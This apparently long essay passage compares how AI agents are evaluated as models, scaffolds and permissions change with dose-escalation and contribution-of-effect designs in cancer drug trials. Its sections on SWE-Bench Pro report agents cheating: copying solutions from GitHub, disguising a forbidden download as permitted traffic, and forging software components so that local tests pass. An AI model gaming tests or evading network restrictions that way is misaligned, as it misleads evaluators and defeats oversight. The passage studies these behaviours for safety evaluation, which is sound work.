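*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which changing the scaffold greatly changed the same model's score. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a small set of coding tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% with SWE-Agent, a scaffold built for software work, and 34% with a generalist one. The same change lowered GPT-5's score from 46% to 12% and o4-mini's by nearly 48 points. On SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in a shared scaffold, but moving Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points. Adding one search tool reversed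 the ranking of two models.

The paper treats a score B as the joint product of a model M and a scaffold H, and splits its variance over many pairs into three parts:

Var(B) = Var_M(mean of B over H) + Var_H(mean of B over M) + interaction

Variation in performance across models and scaffolds can be split into three parts: the average differences between models, the average differences between scaffolds, and the interaction, which is whatever remains. An interaction occurs, for example, when a scaffold that makes the agent check its own work helps an overconfident model more than a cautious one. Zhang and colleagues argue that, for long tasks and models of similar ability, scaffold differences and the interaction together account for more of the variation than model differences do. They accept that an experiment testing each model with each scaffold could prove them wrong.

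*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) gives a further example from τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer-service work and comes with four scaffolds. Switching between them changed the same model's reward by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1, and changed which models ranked higher.

The evaluation group METR found much smaller effects in February 2026. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete about half the time. A METR researcher compared the group's general scaffolds with those that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models. The researcher tested Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and with ReAct, a simple loop of acting and looking at the result, and GPT-5 with OpenAI's Codex and with Triframe, in which several copies of the model propose and rate each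 next step.

The researcher then recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Because Claude Code might have run short of tokens, the researcher quadrupled its budget to 32 million, which barely changed the result. Preliminary figures suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, which would be an interaction between model and scaffold, but METR did not publish numbers for it.

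Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran the most complete experiment, using *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a repaired version of the coding benchmark mentioned above. They tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds, running every combination once on all 642 tasks, for 5,778 runs. One scaffold, mini-swe-agent, gives the model a single command line. The other two add tools for reading, searching and editing files. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

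| | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GLM-5.3** | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| **Kimi K3** | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| **Inkling** | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The best and worst scaffolds were 0.9 points apart for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The task explained 31.7% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.65%, the scaffold 0.29%, and the interaction of model and scaffold 0.36%. The remaining 65% was variation from run to run on particular tasks. The scaffold had more effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with Pi and 2.6 million with mini-swe-agent.

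### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement arises because a share of variance and a gap in points are different measures, so a large gap can explain a modest share of the variance. For example, Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with one scaffold and 34% with the other. Each run either succeeds or fails, so with an average success rate of 51%, the variance of a single run is 0.51 × 0.49, or about 0.25. Each scaffold is 17 points from the average, which contributes 0.17², or about 0.029. The 34-point gap therefore explains only about 12% of the variance.

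The share shrinks with the square of the gap, so a small gap gives a very small share. Averaged over the three models, Pi solved 92.2% of tasks and OpenCode 95.2%, and this three-point difference accounts for most of the scaffold's 0.29%. But agents failed about 1.6 times as often with Pi as with OpenCode. With Inkling, the failure rate rose from 8.4% with OpenCode to 15.9% with Pi.

Variance shares are therefore a poor guide to rare harms. In the invented table for the office agent, with deletion rates of 1%, 2%, 2% and 20%, the interaction would explain about 3% of the variance, and each separate change about 4%. A reader who saw only those shares might conclude that neither change mattered much, although together they raised the deletion rate from 1% to 20%.

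The arithmetic explains only part of the disagreement, since gaps of 0.9 and 34 points are far apart on any measure. Scaffold quality probably explains much of the rest. The 34-point gaps come from giving coding tasks to a generalist scaffold instead of one built for them, whereas METR and Dan and colleagues compared scaffolds that could all do the job. Once a scaffold lets the model run commands, see the results and try again, extra features seem to add little for a strong model. A weaker model may depend more on the details, as Inkling did with Pi.

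Strong models also leave less room for a gap between scaffolds. If every combination solves about 96% of the tasks, no scaffold can be 34 points better than another. The results that Zhang, Xu and colleagues collected mostly come from older models on harder or faultier benchmarks, and Dan and colleagues had to repair or discard 480 of the 731 tasks in the original SWE-Bench Pro. Differences in permissions may also explain some apparent scaffold effects. With the network open, a frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and only 237 of those solutions held up after the researchers blocked the site. A scaffold with web access could gain points in the same way. Nobody has shown that this accounts for Claude Code's 9.5-point advantage, but a comparison that doesn't fix network access can't rule it out.

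The experiment on SWE-Bench Pro V2 gives only weak support for the claim about variance, which concerns models of similar ability. Across all three models, the choice of model accounts for 2.65% of the variance, about four times as much as the scaffold and interaction together. But Inkling is clearly weaker than the other two models. Without it, a calculation from the table's other two rows puts the scaffold and interaction at about twice the model's share. Much of this may be chance, because the largest difference between any two cells in those rows is 2.1 points, and each cell has a standard error of 0.6 to 1.4 points.

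A scaffold can also handle so much of a task that the model hardly affects the score. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found this in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, where an agent must download trade records from an unreliable source, clean them and submit them. The original scaffold retried failed downloads, removed duplicates and submitted the result by itself. With it, Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The scoring program also checked only the form of a submission, not its content, so invented records scored as well as correct ones.

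The researchers then tested seven models in all four pairings of old and new scaffold with old and new scoring. With the old scaffold, the models tied under either scoring method. Real differences appeared only when the models had to do the work themselves and the scoring compared their records with the correct ones. In that setting, the scores of eight models ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5.

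Changing the model therefore had no effect on the old scaffold but determined almost the entire result on the new one. A company that tests a new model only inside a scaffold that corrects its mistakes could approve it and then find those mistakes in a product with a thinner scaffold. Averages can also hide faults. In the corrected test, GPT-4o ranked fifth by mean score, but its worst run scored zero, while the worst run of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.787.

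### Scaffolding and safety scores

The effect of scaffolding on safety needs its own evidence, because a model that completes more tasks doesn't necessarily cause less harm. Gringras ran six leading models from February 2026 on four benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusals. Each model answered largely the same questions directly and inside three scaffolds, which gave 60,112 scored results. Gringras registered the plan beforehand but added the sycophancy benchmark later.

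On average, ReAct and a setup with several cooperating agents each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points. Gringras had decided in advance to treat a scaffold as equivalent to none if the difference was within two points. The third scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model, and combines their answers. It lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14.

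Much of the map-reduce effect may come from the test format. Three of the four benchmarks, all except the needless-refusal one, were multiple-choice. Map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split one of their questions, so the copies of the model were answering an open-ended question. In a separate experiment, Gringras asked otherwise identical questions with and without options. Removing the options raised the bias score by 4.8 points and the sycophancy score by 19.6, but lowered the general knowledge score by 9.2. The two formats needed different scoring methods, so these gaps don't measure a change in the models themselves. A scaffold that gave each copy the whole question barely changed the results within either format.

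The benchmark explained 15.1% of the variance in the results, mostly because some benchmarks are harder than others. The scaffold explained 0.5%, but this doesn't mean that scaffolding is harmless, because opposite effects cancel out in an average. With map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6 gave 16.8 points fewer non-sycophantic answers, while Llama 4 gave 18.8 points more on the same questions, so the average of the two is a gain of one point. The interaction, which is the difference between these two effects, is 35.6 points, nearly five times the scaffold's overall average effect.

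Map-reduce has no fixed place among the scaffolding levels in the partial order, because it raised risk for one model and lowered it for another. A developer who replaces the model has to test the scaffold again, even if it passed with the old model. Gringras similarly concludes that each configuration needs its own test, and advises against basing release decisions on one composite safety score. The estimated reliability of such a score was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.88, which is too wide to tell whether the score is useless or quite good.

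The results depend heavily on how researchers score the answers. Gringras used a language model to judge open answers and calculated that a simpler program, which detects refusals by keywords, would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Gringras also built the testing software largely with Opus 4.6, one of the tested models, and asks for an independent replication. The map-reduce effect remained, however, when the analysis left Opus out.

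Gringras cites other work that found larger effects when agents act instead of answering questions. In a test with 750 tasks for embodied agents, such as robots, the agent's design affected safety more than the choice of model. In another study, safety training on conversations did not prevent misaligned behaviour once the model worked as an agent. That would be a dangerous interaction between post-training and scaffolding, because the model would pass all the developer's conversational tests. Question-and-answer tests are poor at finding such effects, so the small averages in the 60,112 results are weak evidence about agents with tools.

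### Permissions

None of the experiments described so far varied permissions across several levels of access while holding the model and scaffold fixed. The closest evidence comes from the repair of SWE-Bench Pro, where Dan and colleagues changed one permission, internet access, to stop agents from cheating.

With the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs, and in 25 of those it downloaded the project it was supposed to fix. This stopped completely when access was limited to the model's own server. The restriction also blocked a forbidden download request that a Gemini model, in one run, had disguised as traffic to that server. As one would expect, network permission directly affected a harm that requires network access.

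However, closing the network did not end the cheating. When agents could not download a software component, some built a fake one. Gemini forged or altered components in three tasks, and Opus 5 and Inkling each forged one. All of these solutions passed when the researchers graded them in the agent's own workspace, and all failed in a clean copy. An agent that can download the real component has little reason to forge it, so withdrawing a permission may make some kinds of misconduct more likely. To confirm this, a developer would need the number of forgeries with the network open, which Dan and colleagues don't give. If so, a lower level isn't safer against every harm, even for permissions, the axis with the most obvious order.

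OpenAI has described a related problem with an internal model that it designed to work autonomously for very long periods, and which disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI's explanation, that persistence gives a model more opportunities for unwanted actions, is plausible, but it is based on one system in which the model, its training and the length of its runs all differed from earlier ones. Measuring the effect of permissions would have required running the same model for the same length of time with less access and counting the incidents.

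## Raising one axis at a time or several together

Running the same model with less access would change only one of the four axes. Similarly, investigators in combination trials usually raise the dose of only one drug at a time, and statisticians have measured the drawbacks of doing so. Whether AI developers should follow this practice depends on how far the same drawbacks and benefits apply to them.

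### Which steps a trial allows

After each cohort, a trial's rules limit which combinations the next patients may receive, and the investigators choose among those. In *Escalation strategies for combination therapy Phase I trials* (2012), Michael Sweeting and Adrian Mander compared three sets of permitted steps. The strictest set lets investigators change only one drug, by one level. A wider set adds diagonal escalation, which raises both drugs by one level at once. The widest also allows a return to any combination that earlier patients have taken.

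Returning to an earlier combination helps when a trial has ended up in one corner of the grid. Suppose patients are taking the sixth level of drug A with the first level of drug B. Reaching the opposite corner through neighbouring combinations would take five more cohorts. If an earlier cohort took the third level of A with the fourth level of B, the investigators can return straight to that combination and have only two steps left.

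Most trials ban diagonal escalation, which raises both drugs one level at once, because they ban skipping doses and a diagonal step skips the combinations in which only one drug is raised. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Ci3+3 Design for Dual-Agent Combination Dose-Finding Clinical Trials*, describe the ban as usual practice. Sweeting and Mander thought clinicians might accept diagonal steps anyway. Investigators have normally tested each drug alone first, so the doses they choose for a combination trial are already close to the useful range.

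Wang and colleagues cite a review of 543 papers on combination trials. In 381 of them, investigators raised the dose of only one drug and kept the others fixed throughout. Such a trial can't show whether patients would have tolerated a higher dose of the fixed drugs.

### What diagonal steps gain and cost

Sweeting and Mander based their simulations on a trial of two chemotherapy drugs, gemcitabine and cyclophosphamide. Each drug had six levels, from 20% to 95% of the dose that patients tolerate when they take it alone. The researchers enrolled 40 patients in each simulated trial, in pairs, and gave the first pair the lowest combination. After each pair, they updated the six-parameter model of Thall and colleagues and gave the next pair the permitted combination whose estimated toxicity rate was closest to the 30% target. They ran 1,000 trials for each set of steps in each of four scenarios.

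When the true toxicity matched the doctors' expectations, dosing settled around the target after about 10 patients with diagonal steps and about 20 without. The difference comes from the doctors' estimates, in which each drug's risk hardly rises at low doses and then climbs quickly. Without diagonal steps, once drug A is ahead, another step in A brings the estimated risk closer to the 30% target than a first step in B would, so the trial raises A to its highest level before raising B. On the starting estimates, this path passes through 3%, 6%, 10%, 18%, 23% and 27% before reaching 30%, while the path with diagonal steps passes through only 5%, 14% and 23%.

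The edge path also limits what the trial can find. The grid had four maximum tolerated combinations, but under the one-drug rule a large share of patients received the same one, the highest level of A with the third level of B, and few received any of the other three.

The table gives the results for all four scenarios. In each cell, the first figure is for the rule that raises one drug at a time and the second is for the rule that adds diagonal steps. The target range is a true toxicity rate of 25% to 34%.

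| True toxicity | Patients below the range | Patients in the range | Patients above the range | Maximum tolerated combinations recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As doctors expected | 44.7%, 34.0% | 39.3%, 42.1% | 16.0%, 24.0% | 16%, 18% |
| Jumps sharply above the target | 46.6%, 35.0% | 29.7%, 36.5% | 23.6%, 28.4% | 18%, 21% |
| Drug A more toxic than expected | 25.8%, 20.8% | 21.5%, 27.6% | 52.7%, 51.6% | 8%, 10% |
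| Almost flat | 31.6%, 28.5% | 59.3%, 59.1% | 9.2%, 12.5% | 7%, 7% |

In the first scenario, diagonal steps meant that about four fewer of the 40 patients received too low a dose. About one more patient received a dose in the target range, and about three more received a dose above it. Sweeting and Mander report an overall reduction of 20% to 50% in underdosed patients, but these figures imply 10% to 25%.

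Overshooting was more dangerous on steep surfaces. In the second scenario, one level too many raises the risk from 30% to 45%. Diagonal steps increased the share of patients on combinations with a risk of at least 45% from 5.3% to 7.6% in that scenario, and from 8.2% to 10.0% in the third. In the other two, almost no patients received such a combination under either rule. In the third scenario, over half the patients received too much even when the trials raised one drug at a time, probably because the trials tended to raise drug A first, and drug A was the one the doctors had misjudged.

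The gain in tolerated combinations was at most three percentage points, which only weakly supports the paper's claim that one-drug rules identify fewer of them. Sweeting and Mander got a larger gain by choosing, among permitted combinations with an estimated toxicity within 2.5 points of the target, the one that would be most informative about the model's parameters. Trials that used this rule and raised one drug at a time recommended 22%, 27%, 12% and 9% of the tolerated combinations in the four scenarios, more than trials with diagonal steps did without it. Allowing trials to return to earlier combinations added little. Investigators can therefore learn more about the grid while raising one drug at a time if they choose each step partly for what they will learn from it.

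### The rules of newer designs

Mander and Sweeting later introduced the PIPE design in *A product of independent beta probabilities dose escalation design* (2015). After each cohort, investigators estimate the contour between tolerable and overly toxic combinations, then test combinations next to it, favouring those that few patients have taken. Mander and Sweeting had argued for diagonal escalation three years earlier, but the version of PIPE that Barnett and colleagues tested does not allow it, and neither do the other four newer designs in that comparison.

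BOIN uses the same cut-offs for two drugs as for one. If the observed toxicity rate at the current combination is low enough to escalate, investigators raise either A or B by one level. They pick the combination more likely to have a true toxicity rate between the cut-offs, or choose at random if no patient has received either. Keyboard differs mainly in its rule for going up or down. Investigators divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and find the one most likely to contain the true rate. The Waterfall design splits the grid into a series of smaller trials, each following a single line of increasing doses.

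The surface-free design and PIPE also let investigators lower both drugs' doses at once, to move quickly away from a toxic combination, or raise one drug's dose while lowering the other's.

Barnett and colleagues tested all five designs on the same three-by-three grid of dose combinations, with 36 patients in cohorts of three and a target toxicity rate of 30%. They tuned each design by the same procedure and simulated 2,000 trials in each scenario. The table gives averages over 13 scenarios. A combination is acceptable if its true toxicity rate is between 16% and 33%.

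| Design | Permitted steps besides changing one drug | Right combination chosen | Acceptable combination chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOIN | None | 39.8% | 58.7% |
| Keyboard | None | 42.4% | 62.1% |
| Waterfall | None | 32.3% | 53.4% |
| Surface-free | Lower both, or raise one and lower the other | 41.6% | 59.0% |
| PIPE | Lower both, or raise one and lower the other | 31.2% | 56.0% |

The permitted steps don't explain these differences. PIPE and the surface-free design allow the same steps, but PIPE recommended an overly toxic combination in 9.2% of trials, compared with 20.4% for the surface-free design. PIPE's rate was lower because its final choice must lie below the estimated contour. The same rule led PIPE to choose the highest doses of both drugs only 5.5% of the time when that combination was correct.

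Banning diagonal escalation doesn't ensure safety either. The Bayesian logistic regression model, one of three older designs in the comparison, also bans it. But the tuned starting assumptions made this design escalate aggressively, so it exposed many more patients to overly toxic combinations than the newer designs did.

The study by Wang and colleagues gives some evidence on diagonal escalation. Two of its nine designs allow investigators to raise both drugs' doses at once at any point in the trial. One, a hierarchical Bayesian design, gave more patients overly toxic combinations than any other design in several scenarios. The other, a generalized version of the continual reassessment method, did not overdose an unusually large number. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because it assigns patients one at a time, so an excessive dose increase reaches one patient instead of three. Neither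 design models interaction between the drugs, so that omission can't explain the difference. But the designs also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of cohort size.

Raising one drug at a time can also lead a trial past a combination that already showed too much toxicity. *A model-assisted design for phase I oncology drug combination trials incorporating backfill* (Celum and Bagley, 2026) gives an example under the two-drug BOIN rules. Three of six patients have toxicities on the lowest level of drug A with the third level of drug B, so the investigators lower B by one level. The next cohorts do well, and the investigators raise A by one level and then B by one level. The trial is now at a combination with the same level of B as the one that failed and a higher level of A. Three patients take this combination without toxicity, and the rules recommend going higher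 still because they consider only the results at the current combination.

Celum and Bagley's own design adds backfill. While investigators wait for a cohort's results, they give further patients lower combinations that have already passed and have helped at least one patient. If the results at a lower combination turn bad, the investigators pool them with the results at higher combinations before escalating. In the simulations with up to 30 patients in the escalation part, backfill reduced the share of trials that recommended an overly toxic combination in all 12 scenarios where this could happen, in one case from 24.5% to 11.4%. Part of the gain may come from sample size, since trials with backfill averaged 43 patients instead of 27. But when the highest combination was the right one, the design found it less often with backfill (45.2% of trials) than without (57.8%), which Celum and Bagley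 attribute to false alarms at lower doses.

### The case for one axis at a time in AI

The case for raising one AI scaling axis at a time assumes that doing so limits surprises, lets developers see which change caused a new behaviour, and is practical for them. This version of the argument adapts the reasons for caution in drug trials and does not come from an established literature on AI.

Raising one axis at a time reduces surprise only in some cases. Two single steps lead to the same combination as one diagonal step, and the full interaction appears at the second step. With the office agent, the deletion rate is 2% after the first step and 20% after the second, so the halfway measurement gives no warning. The halfway measurement is more useful on the invented grid of model scale against permissions. There, going from the medium model that can edit files to the large model that can also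 send email raises the rate of serious harm from 0.3% to 3%. A company that first changes only the model will measure 0.9%, and one that first changes only the permissions will measure 0.8%. Both rates are just under the company's limit of 1%, which gives it a reason to stop.

Critics can object that the one-at-a-time rule misses interactions. The objection is right about developers who test each change separately and then release all the passing changes together, as the office agent showed. Other developers keep each change that passes and add the next one to it, so they test every combination on their path, including the one they release. For them the rule needs only an amendment, which is that they must run the full set of tests after every step, however small the last few increases were.

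Developers also need to avoid the detour that Celum and Bagley describe. If an agent with server access fails on the old model, a few clean runs with the same access on a newer model are not enough to clear it. Developers can borrow backfill from dose-finding trials, because the released version stays in use while they test the next one. Any faults that users report in the released version should count against a new version that includes everything in the released one.

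The premise about attribution is sounder, but it doesn't require a ban on diagonal steps. When a behaviour appears after a step on one axis, the developer knows that undoing the step should remove it, which is enough to repair the product. After a diagonal step, the developer can learn the same thing by testing the two versions in between, and needs to do so only if something has gone wrong. For example, a company that has replaced both the model and the scaffolding can run the new model in the old scaffolding within minutes. But when engineers merge several post-training changes into one training run, there is no intermediate model to test. Attribution is therefore a reason to keep old versions in working order and to separate changes that would otherwise share a training run.

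Raising four axes from the lowest of three levels to the highest takes eight steps one axis at a time, or two if all four go up together. The extra tests cost little compared with training a model. The harder problem is that some axes can't be raised alone. A larger base model needs its own post-training before anyone can use it as an assistant, and a new model often needs changes to the software around it.

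METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, in November 2025. The interface to the model lacked a setting that METR's scaffold had relied on, so each action used more tokens. METR raised the budget to 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest it had ever used. The model's time horizon was 2 hours and 42 minutes in METR's own scaffold. In OpenAI's Codex scaffold, the estimate was under an hour, although METR could not use exactly the same tasks. An evaluator who held the scaffolding fixed as a precaution could therefore have greatly underestimated the model.

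Because of this objection, the rule cannot hold as a general ban, at least for scale, post-training and scaffolding. The objection doesn't apply to permissions, because a new model can run with its predecessor's access or less, so permissions should still not rise in the same step as anything else. The other three axes may rise together when they have to, provided that the developer tests the result as a whole, as one new combination.

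The remaining objection to single steps is that they leave much of the grid untested. Eight single steps test nine of the 81 combinations, including the starting one. This matters less to an AI developer than to a doctor looking for the best drug combination, because the developer needs to clear only the combinations it will release. It matters more when customers choose the scaffolding or permissions themselves, since they may pick an untested combination.

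Dose-finding designs can try more combinations without raising both drugs at once. Barnett and colleagues ran five designs on one set of patient responses, based on the neratinib and temsirolimus trial. BOIN and Keyboard raised neratinib first and tried six of the nine combinations. Waterfall also changes one drug at a time, but it tried eight because it works through the grid line by line.

Yuan and colleagues escalate doses along a fixed path until the results no longer support escalation, then allow single steps anywhere on the grid. By default, the path alternates between the two drugs. Across 100 scenarios with up to 96 patients, neither the choice of path nor whether they used one made much difference. A developer can likewise alternate between axes and return to earlier combinations to explore a different direction, so the objection is a reason to amend the rule rather than abandon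 it.

The choice also depends on two differences between patients and AI systems. A cancer patient on too low a dose may miss a chance of effective treatment, so reaching the target dose ten patients sooner matters morally, whereas a test run with a weak agent harms nobody and slower steps mainly cause delay. Too high a dose harms the patient, but an agent that misbehaves in a secure test environment does not harm users. A developer can therefore explore diagonal steps inside the test environment, where they save time, and be stricter about steps in what it releases. This holds only while the environment contains the agent, which is less certain for the most capable systems.

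### How large a step may be

A ban on skipping dose levels can still allow a dangerous jump if the levels are far apart. Sweeting and Mander placed their six levels closer together towards the top, at 20%, 50%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% of each drug's tolerated dose. They advise investigators who worry about overshooting to use a finer grid, and to decide on the levels and the permitted steps together. *A Novel Method for Inserting Dose Levels Mid‐Trial* (2026) uses PIPE and the Bayesian logistic regression model to study how to add levels while a combination trial is running.

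Smaller steps help with interactions in particular. Take the earlier model by Tighiouart and colleagues, in which β₃ is the interaction term, and raise drug A by h and drug B by k in one step. The log-odds rise by the sum of what the two increases would add separately, plus

β₃ × h × k

Halving both increases therefore cuts this extra term to a quarter. In the steep scenario described earlier, where β₃ was 40, increasing each drug by a fifth of its range gives an extra term of 1.6, which multiplies the odds of toxicity by about 5. Increasing each by a tenth gives 0.4, which multiplies the odds by about 1.5. Two small diagonal steps with a test in between are less likely to cause unexpected toxicity than one large step.

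AI scaling axes have no natural levels, so "one step" can mean anything from a new line in a system prompt to a new generation of models. Developers often argue that a change is small enough that the old system's safety findings still apply to the new one. If the argument holds, they can skip most of the tests. METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max makes a careful version of this argument, limited to two dangers: AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, and AI that can survive and spread independently of humans.

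METR reasoned in four steps:

1. Its earlier assessment of GPT-5 had found that further incremental development was unlikely to create either danger.
2. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was an incremental improvement. Its time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes was in line with the trend and not far above GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes, and METR saw no "risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives".
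3. Even on an aggressive extrapolation, the time horizon of OpenAI's models would be about 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. METR considered models with horizons below 20 hours too unreliable for either danger.
4. The risk from models that stayed on trend over those six months was therefore low.

The second step depends on the other axes changing very little. METR based this step partly on OpenAI's assurances about all four axes. OpenAI stated that the model's capabilities were in line with the growth in effective training compute (scale), that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning (post-training), that METR had received any tools or techniques known to improve performance drastically (scaffolding), and that the model had no access to security-critical functions without some human oversight (permissions). METR did not verify these statements, and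 OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication.

The argument is looser than a dose-finding trial in one way. In a trial, a clean result at one dose allows investigators to try the next dose, but they never count it as a result for the next dose. METR intended its finding about GPT-5 to cover later models that did not yet exist, as long as they were incremental. However, METR spent two weeks testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before applying the finding to it.

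The weakest point is the definition of "incremental". METR defined it as a gain in capability no greater than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, with no meaningful risk-relevant change to the architecture or to what the model could do in its environment. But a change is called incremental to reduce the testing it needs, and a developer cannot know how much capability a model has gained without testing it. METR acknowledged the circularity and said it would define future assessments by inputs, such as months of development or increases in computing power.

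Inputs solve that problem, but a small input can have a large effect. The four base models that Tice and colleagues trained had almost the same amount of training data but behaved very differently. Claude Code's quality fell after a change of a sentence or two that limited the length of its answers.

Small increases also add up. The time horizon rose by about 18% from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and ten increases of that size would multiply it by more than five, even though each would look minor on its own. METR guards against this by comparing its forecast with a fixed ceiling of 20 hours. A developer who compares each version only with its predecessor lacks this protection.

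The evaluation itself relied on the same reasoning. METR received one checkpoint on November 4 and another on November 7. On November 12 it learned that a bug might have affected its results, so it had to collect them again. Some of its evidence still came from the first checkpoint, including its review of why runs had failed. Using that evidence was reasonable because the two checkpoints were probably very similar, but it was another case of applying a finding from one version to the next without a new test.

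Company policies give little guidance on how small a change has to be. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve AI companies. Nine of them specify when or how often to evaluate models, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment. A fixed schedule limits the size of a change only indirectly, because more axes can change during a longer gap between tests.

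A small-change argument is strongest when it compares one measured danger with a fixed limit and the other axes have not changed. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came close to meeting those conditions for the two dangers that METR examined. METR did not assess the model's alignment or its potential for misuse, so the argument does not cover either. A company could not use the argument at all if it released a model with the same modest gain in capability but also gave it a longer working loop and access to the company's servers, because nobody would have measured how the gain interacts with the other two changes.

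## Designs that show what each change contributed

Measuring how several changes interact requires a test designed for that purpose. Drug companies have to run such tests because regulators want to know what each drug in a combination adds. Statisticians worked out long ago which versions of a treatment to compare and how many patients the comparison needs. Much of their arithmetic also fits AI systems, but applying it to the four axes is an extrapolation, not established practice.

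### What the FDA asks of drug combinations

A company that wants to sell a new combination of cancer drugs in the United States must show that the combination is safe and effective and that each drug contributes to the benefit. FDA's July 2025 draft guidance, *Development of Cancer Drugs for Use in Novel Combination*, covers the second requirement, which the agency calls the contribution of effect. Every extra drug can add toxicity, so patients should not take one that doesn't help them.

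FDA prefers a randomized factorial trial, which here splits patients into four groups, called arms. One arm gets both drugs, one gets drug A alone, one gets drug B alone, and one gets the standard of care. FDA measures each drug's contribution by leaving it out, so A's contribution is the difference in outcomes between the arm that gets both drugs and the arm that gets B alone, and B's is the difference between both drugs and A alone. As with the office agent, these contributions need not add up to the total effect.

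Friends of Cancer Research's *Assessing Contribution of Effect (COE) in Oncology Combination Therapies* (2025) describes one example, a melanoma trial called CheckMate 067. The median time before the cancer grew or the patient died was 11.5 months with nivolumab and ipilimumab together, 6.9 months with nivolumab alone, and 2.9 months with ipilimumab alone. Removing ipilimumab from the combination therefore lowers the median by 4.6 months, and removing nivolumab lowers it by 8.6. If these differences are taken as each drug's contribution, they add up to 13.2 months, which is more than the combination's full 11.5.

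If one drug does almost nothing alone, FDA accepts a three-arm trial that leaves out the arm testing that drug by itself. Only the comparison between the combination and the active drug alone then shows what the other drug adds. Friends of Cancer Research, a US advocacy group, points out that three-arm trials often don't formally test this comparison, and instead compare both arms with the standard of care. In BEACON, a colorectal cancer trial, median survival was 9.0 months on three drugs, 8.4 months on two of them, and 5.4 months on the standard chemotherapy. Both regimens clearly beat chemotherapy, so a company that made only those comparisons could have sold all three drugs. The third drug had added side effects but no significant benefit, so doctors went forward with two.

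Investigators can also start with all four arms and close a single-drug arm early if it is plainly doing worse. They have to fix the rules for closing it beforehand, because repeated looks at the data raise the chance of a false positive. Closing an arm early also requires an early measure, usually whether tumours shrink, and FDA warns that a drug may help shrink tumours without helping anyone live longer. Thorlund, Golchi and Mills (2017), in *Bayesian adaptive clinical trials of combination treatments*, simulated a trial with arms for A, B and both, and four interim looks. They assumed that the combination works better than either drug alone. This reduces the number of patients needed when the assumption is true, but it means assuming part of what a contribution-of-effect trial is supposed to find out.

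The last option is to replace an arm with outside data, such as records of patients who took drug A alone in an earlier trial. FDA will consider this when, for example, the disease takes a very predictable course or the combination has a very large effect. It wants individual patient records detailed enough to check that the two groups were comparable. Published averages are useful only for suggesting hypotheses. In the most extreme cases, the data need not come from patients. A later notice beside The Pink Sheet's *Co-Development Guidance Gives More Attention To IND, NDA/BLA Submissions* (2013) describes an Ebola treatment made of three antibodies. Nobody could test them separately in people with such a lethal disease, so FDA accepted nonclinical data instead.

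### Objections, and what the guidance leaves out

Most commenters on the draft accepted the aim but objected to the burden. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2025) wrote that factorial trials often need more patients than a rare cancer has, and that it may be unethical to put people in a single-drug arm that doctors expect to do worse. It asked how large an effect would excuse a company from running the full design, and whether a trial could assign three patients to the combination for every one in each other arm. *Stakeholders seek clarity from FDA on cancer drug combo guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the drug company EMD Serono went further, asking FDA to accept as evidence computer models of how the drugs act, and sometimes to waive the separate assessment altogether.

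FDA has already approved drug combinations without a full test of what each drug contributed. In the MARIPOSA lung cancer trial, no arm received amivantamab alone, because patients would not have given up the standard drug, osimertinib, to get it. The trial assigned patients in a 2:2:1 ratio to amivantamab plus lazertinib, osimertinib alone, or lazertinib alone. The median time without progression was 23.7, 16.6 and 18.5 months, respectively. Investigators never formally tested the combination against lazertinib alone, but FDA approved the combination. Friends of Cancer Research treats this as a reasonable compromise, and it probably was one, because an earlier trial had suggested that lazertinib and osimertinib perform alike.

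FDA has not settled these points. Its *Oncology Center of Excellence Guidance Documents* still listed the document as a draft in July 2026, and there is no sign of a final version since.

The guidance also covers only benefit. For safety and dosing, it refers companies to FDA's *Codevelopment of Two or More New Investigational Drugs for Use in Combination* (2013). FDA asks companies there to find the maximum tolerated dose of each drug separately where they can, and suggests giving the same people drug A, then drug B, then both. If unexpected toxicity appears in phase 2 and the company can attribute it to one drug, it may be able to continue with a lower dose of that drug. If it can't, it may have to run more studies to identify the more toxic drug before phase 3. Companies therefore routinely have to show what each drug contributes to the benefit before approval, but often have to ask what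 each contributes to the harm only after something has gone wrong.

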